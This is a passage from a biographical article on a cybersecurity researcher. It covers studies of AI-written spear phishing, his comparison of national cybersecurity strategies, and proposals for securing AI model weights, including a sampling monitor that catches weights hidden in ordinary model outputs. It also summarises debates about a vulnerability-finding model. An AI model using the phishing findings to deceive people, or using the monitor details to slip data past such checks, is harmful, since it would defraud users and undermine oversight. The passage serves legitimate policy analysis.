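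Two surveys from 2026 are consistent with these results, although they measured opinions rather than clicks. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), 70 people found AI-written spear phishing less suspicious than real spear phishing emails, and on average less suspicious than harmless ones. For *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues at Brigham Young University showed 180 working adults AI-written emails with four levels of personal detail, from the name of the workplace up to a colleague and a shared project. With each extra level, the odds that a participant would choose to open the link rose by 28 percent. The participants knew the emails were simulated phishing, so their choices are weak evidence of how often they would click in their own inboxes.

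The Brigham Young and Braunschweig results seem to conflict on the value of more information. In Braunschweig, the employees with the longest profiles clicked only about half as often as the others. Accuracy may explain the difference. Francia and colleagues got the details from the participants themselves, and even then wrong or vague details made people suspicious. In Braunschweig the system collected the details from the web, and Czybik and colleagues found that it lost more of them or made them vague when it had more material. People with a large public presence may also be more careful.

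The studies reached different results on whether AI matches human experts. In *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (2024), a large university experiment with emails that appeared to be internal, AI-written and human-written messages did about equally well. In Braunschweig, a senior researcher wrote individually to 100 employees, with the same information as the AI and seven minutes for each. Of the 99 who got the email, 24 percent clicked, compared with 10 percent for the AI's emails. The gap is too large to be chance, and the advance warning can't explain it because both groups had received it.

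Both sides wrote for each recipient, which made this a more even comparison than the study of 101 people. But Czybik and colleagues used small models that run on a single graphics processor, because of privacy rules and because they assumed an attacker who wanted to avoid commercial services. In a small trial, ChatGPT wrote better profiles than their models did. The result is evidence against the "on par" claim for weak models, but it is much weaker evidence about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and weaker still about the leading models of late 2026. None of these studies compared one of those leading models with experts writing to each recipient.

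## Policy work, views on AI risk and present role

Alongside the phishing experiments, Heiding worked on cybersecurity policy at Harvard. His main project compared how governments plan their defenses. He discussed it in the summer of 2024 in *A Framework for Evaluating National Cybersecurity Strategies*, a Redefining CyberSecurity interview for that year's Black Hat conference.

### Seven national strategies

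In a national cybersecurity strategy, a government explains what it will protect, who is responsible and what it plans to do. By September 2024, 132 countries had one, and nearly half of those had written only one version. In *Cybersecurity Strategy Scorecard*, Heiding, O'Neill and Price (2025) compared the strategies of Australia, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Alex O'Neill was an independent researcher and Lachlan Price a Harvard master's student. The slides for Heiding's (2024) talk *National Cybersecurity Strategies* also list Eric Rosenbach, a Harvard lecturer in public policy, as a team member.

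The team chose technically advanced countries that had published a detailed strategy in English since 2021 and that support "the rules-based international order". They had hoped to include a Middle Eastern country, but most of the candidates' strategies were too old or not detailed enough.

They also wanted to avoid the single scores of earlier rankings. In the 2024 index of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that relies partly on countries' own answers, Bangladesh came out slightly ahead of Australia, and Egypt got 100 out of 100. Heiding and his co-authors found this implausible. They instead rated each country against the other six as leading, meeting the bar or lagging on 70 criteria, which makes 490 ratings. According to the Belfer Center's *Cybersecurity Strategy Scorecard*, the criteria fall into five categories:

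- protecting people and infrastructure
- generating capacity, such as a skilled workforce and a security industry
- building partnerships with companies and other countries
- codifying roles and responsibilities
- communicating clear policy

The team first checked each strategy against 269 yes-or-no questions to make the ratings less subjective. They didn't publish the answers, so readers can't see which ones led to a given rating. They also interviewed about three dozen people, most of them current or former officials, and had more than a dozen experts review the results.

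The American strategy got the highest marks, though it did badly on protecting individuals and their data. The team also praised the Australian, British and Singaporean strategies. Germany's was detailed but had no strong overall vision, and the country's plan for protecting critical infrastructure dated from 2009. South Korea's had a clear aim, countering North Korea, but too few concrete measures. Japan's was also among the weaker ones, though it paid attention to vulnerable groups such as the elderly. Most of the others neglected these groups, as well as small businesses. Most of the seven also gave companies too little reason to invest in security, a problem Heiding returned to when he discussed AI-written code.

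These ratings assess strategy documents, so they can't show which country is hardest to attack. Heiding and his colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they measured intent because governments publish too little about results and because it is very hard to prove that a policy prevented an attack. They also acknowledge that relative ratings don't show how large the gaps between strategies are, and that such ratings favor recent strategies, whose writers could learn from older ones.

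Two of the results fit badly with the team's method. Heiding and his co-authors criticize other rankings for adding up unlike policies, but they must have added up their own ratings in some way to rank the United States first. They also left out most laws, yet gave Germany and the United Kingdom strong ratings for data protection because of the GDPR, the European privacy law.

### Briefings, teaching and the April panel

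It is unclear how much of this work reached American lawmakers. According to the Belfer Center, House and Senate staff invited Heiding to brief them on AI-powered cyberattacks. A biography for the Berkman Klein Center's April 2026 event *Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* says he has briefed Congress. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) says he briefs Congress "regularly" and also advises foreign governments. None of the three biographies gives a date or names a committee or government. Staff briefings are often private, so the missing details prove little, but the Belfer Center's account is the most modest and therefore the safest to repeat.

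Besides the Business School course on generative AI, he taught at the Kennedy School, where the Belfer Center lists him as a teaching fellow for a course on national and international security. According to his Belfer-era biography at Lawfare, he co-taught that course and another on managing risk in information systems. He also worked with the World Economic Forum on cybercrime. According to KTH, he helped different industries share information, advised them on using AI for defense and publicized examples of success. He also wrote for the Forum's website about the comparison of strategies.

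On 3 April 2026 Heiding moderated a panel at Harvard on agentic AI, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight. The speakers were James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist; Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy at Tufts University; and Robert Knake, who as a White House official had led the writing of the American strategy that Heiding's team rated highest. The Harvard Gazette's *Time for government, business leaders to figure out AI cybersecurity regulation* reports the speakers' opinions, not Heiding's. Knake wanted to hold software makers liable unless they had taken basic precautions. All three opposed letting companies strike back at hackers, and Wolff expected the companies keenest to do so to be reckless ones with few lawyers.

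### Protecting the AI companies

Heiding sets out his own proposals most clearly in *America's Endangered AI*, an article he wrote with Chris Inglis, a former US National Cyber Director, for *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026. They argue that foreign governments will try to steal or sabotage American AI, and that the companies building it are poorly protected. They worry most about the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it.

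Heiding and Inglis want to protect "chips, wires, and humans". Chipmakers would build location checks into their chips so that regulators could find and shut down any outside authorized control. Several employees, each with a separate key, would have to approve any access to the most important model weights, as Anthropic reportedly requires already.

They suggest checking the wires, meaning the data that flows in and out of a model, by rerunning a small sample of the model's responses on a trusted, isolated computer and comparing the results. This takes little computing power, and it can work well against a thief who hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking responses, because he has to alter so many of them. If defenders check 1 percent of responses and the thief needs 1,000 altered ones, the chance that none gets checked is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. The difficult part is distinguishing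 an altered response from normal variation.

Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They cite a catalog of more than 300 severe cases of Chinese espionage and theft, and point out that the United States failed to protect its assets in every one. But the catalog leaves out failed attempts, so this would be true however good the defenses were.

Heiding and Inglis's main legal proposal is that Congress make AI systems and their supply chains a formal critical infrastructure sector, like energy or finance. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could then set and enforce minimum security requirements, coordinate the response to attacks and receive mandatory reports of them. They support this with examples from the comparison of national strategies. Britain brings industry experts into government cybersecurity work. Singapore and Australia keep the teams that respond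 to attacks separate from law enforcement, so that companies will report breaches without fear of punishment.

The Singaporean and Australian arrangement is difficult to combine with the main proposal, which would have companies report breaches to the same agency that enforces the rules. Heiding and Inglis also call these foreign policies successful, but the comparison of strategies can't establish that. The policies are sensible to try, though the evidence for them is mostly expert judgment.

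### Claude Mythos and the end of human security testing

In spring 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that had found thousands of vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic first gave access to a limited group of companies so they could patch their software. Heiding and Wolff discussed Mythos with host Tristan Harris in the Center for Humane Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos Has Changed Cybersecurity Forever. What Now?* (2026), a podcast episode of 14 May. Heiding called himself a pessimist, and Wolff joked about her own extreme optimism. Quotations from the episode come from an automated transcript with some obvious errors, so some words may be wrong.

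Heiding argued that much of today's software is safe only because there are too few skilled people to attack all of it. He expected AI to remove that limit, since he thought it could already automate all or nearly all security research, or would be able to within a year or two. He also said that the era of human penetration testers was over. This was a change from his work at KTH, where his group had designed a method to help novice testers do useful work.

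Wolff saw less change for countries such as China, which could already find unknown flaws, than for everyone who couldn't. She also thought that progress might level off once models can find most flaws, and that owning the newest model would then matter less. Heiding replied in the podcast that software keeps changing, so even if AI found every flaw in today's systems, companies would be running different code within a year. Both could be right, since models may stop getting much better at finding flaws while new code introduces more. Safety would then depend on who checks the new code first.

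Heiding expected defenders to have a few months' head start at most before Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could do the same things as Mythos. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that by most assessments China either has such capabilities already or will have them in slightly under a year. That roughly fits his timing, but it covers Chinese AI in general, not just open-weight models, and a Chinese company could build such a model without publishing it.

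Heiding considered the spread of these models a danger, while Wolff thought it could help. A volunteer who maintains free software would have the same tools as a large company. If everyone used them, nearly all flaws would already have been found and patched, and infrastructure would normally be secure. This is possible, but people would have to install patches about as fast as attackers can find flaws, which they have never done.

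### Code that nobody understands

His other technical worry was about software written by AI. He expected AI to write all software before long, perhaps in programming languages of its own, and gave the example of a power failure in Massachusetts. Today somebody can work out what went wrong because a person wrote the code, but in his scenario nobody would be able to do that or know how to restore the electricity.

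Wolff answered that this is an old problem, since large technology companies already depend on code that no current employee understands and that breaks when anyone changes it. She agreed that it would be a bad choice for a power company to replace its software with something no human can read, but said it would still be a choice, which regulators and the public can make deliberately.

Heiding doubted that companies would be free to choose more secure AI-written code. AI can write secure code, he said, but usually only if someone asks for it, and the extra checking costs money because AI companies charge by the amount of text a model processes. If one power company uses the cheaper, faster version, its competitors may have to follow. He would have liked a rule requiring a fifth of the spending on AI-written code to go to security, but he didn't expect one.

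Heiding has the better argument about individual companies, since the comparison of national strategies had also found that governments give them weak incentives to invest in security. Wolff is right that a government could still forbid the practice in power grids. Their disagreement is about whether regulation will come in time, and neither had much evidence on that. The Massachusetts example also depends on a second failure, because an AI that can write the code can probably help repair it. The example becomes frightening if that AI is unavailable or people have reason not to trust it, and Heiding's deeper objection was to being at its mercy.

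### "Much more of a threat"

When Harris asked about international agreements on the podcast, Heiding said he believed AI to be "much more of a threat to humanity than even nuclear weapons", because nuclear weapons could kill a great many people but probably not everyone, while AI could "completely enslave the human race". He was thinking mainly of governments. He said that North Korea, and to some degree China and Russia, already use technology to control their populations, and that AI would make it much easier for a few people to control everyone else. He argued that if the public understood this as well as it understands nuclear weapons, it would press companies and governments to change course.

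Wolff didn't respond to the comparison, and the conversation moved on to insurance. Heiding was comparing the worst that each technology could do, without estimating how likely either outcome is, so his remark is better read as a personal conviction than as a finding. His experiments measured whether AI can deceive people and what an attack costs. The results are relevant to crime and espionage but provide little evidence about whether a government could keep permanent control of a population, which would depend more on surveillance than on phishing or hacking door locks.

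He also feared a slower loss of control through what people read and watch. He said AI companies collect personal information, as social media companies do, and can use it to sell advertising and nudge people's opinions. He thought society had failed to regulate social media and was about to make the same mistake with AI.

### His proposals and Wolff's views

Heiding wanted defenders to get access to powerful models before the public does, and Harris recommended requiring this by law. Harris objected that Anthropic had chosen only a small group of companies for early access, leaving a user of old systems in Nigeria or the Philippines defenseless. Wolff replied that companies such as Microsoft supply software worldwide, so patching their products protects people far beyond the United States. She thought Anthropic's approach might be a sensible first step. But early access works only while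 attackers don't have it too, and Harris cited a Bloomberg report that unauthorized users had reached Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors within weeks.

More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, later took up the argument about a head start. In August 2026 they called for a surge in AI-powered defense during what they described as a narrow "defenders' window", as Otto (2026) reported in *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense*. Their position is close to Heiding's, though several of them sell the AI that such a surge would need.

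He also wanted every company to be able to patch a vulnerability within 24 hours, an idea he credited to Jason Clinton of Anthropic. When he was at KTH, testers commonly gave a manufacturer up to 90 days before publishing a flaw. A day may be realistic for a large online service that controls its own computers, but it is much less so for hospital equipment or a garage-door controller, where the owner may never install the patch. Heiding's former co-author Schneier and Barath Raghavan expect this unevenness. They see Mythos as the first of a series of incremental steps, with perhaps "a few years of constant hacks" while software companies catch up, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026).

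Wolff had described a related problem at the April panel, saying that many organizations have no complete list of the code on their computers and so don't know where to look when someone reports a flaw. In May she advised listeners to install updates promptly, however annoying they are. For companies, she put more hope in insurance. An insurer could refuse to cover certain losses unless the company had run a tool like Mythos and fixed the flaws it found, much as home insurers get people to install smoke detectors.

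Heiding repeated the proposal to treat AI laboratories as critical infrastructure, and was more candid about its drawbacks than in *Foreign Affairs*. He said that adding an official sector, which would be the seventeenth in the United States, might slow AI development and create overlapping rules. He still favored it because it would give policymakers more power to demand security, but he said he didn't think it would happen.

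Finally, he wanted ownership of AI to be less concentrated, with more "people-owned" systems. Wolff had just said that technology has always been a concentrated industry, and that she didn't know whether AI companies would become more powerful than cloud computing companies already are. Heiding agreed that cloud companies are powerful, but he considered AI different in kind from anything before it. Wolff also saw the concentration as a reason to look for alternatives, and mentioned open-weight models. Those are the most obvious way to spread control of AI, but Heiding feared they would give everyone Mythos's abilities. He didn't say how he would spread control without also spreading those abilities. Public ownership of a closed model might do it, but he didn't work out such a plan in the conversation.

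### Present role

GCSP, a foundation in Geneva that trains officials and diplomats in security policy, lists Heiding as a Polymath Fellow in cybersecurity. Its profile also lists two posts in California, as executive director of Menlo Park Intelligence and as a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. It describes his Harvard work in the past tense.

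The profile is undated and does not specify whether Menlo Park Intelligence is a company, a research group or something else. It is also unclear when he left Harvard. The Berkman Klein Center described him as a Kennedy School postdoc for the April 2026 panel, and the Center for Humane Technology introduced him as a research fellow at the school on 14 May. He may have held the Harvard and California posts at the same time, or the two hosts may have used an old biography. The Belfer Center and Lawfare biographies still list the Harvard fellowship as current.
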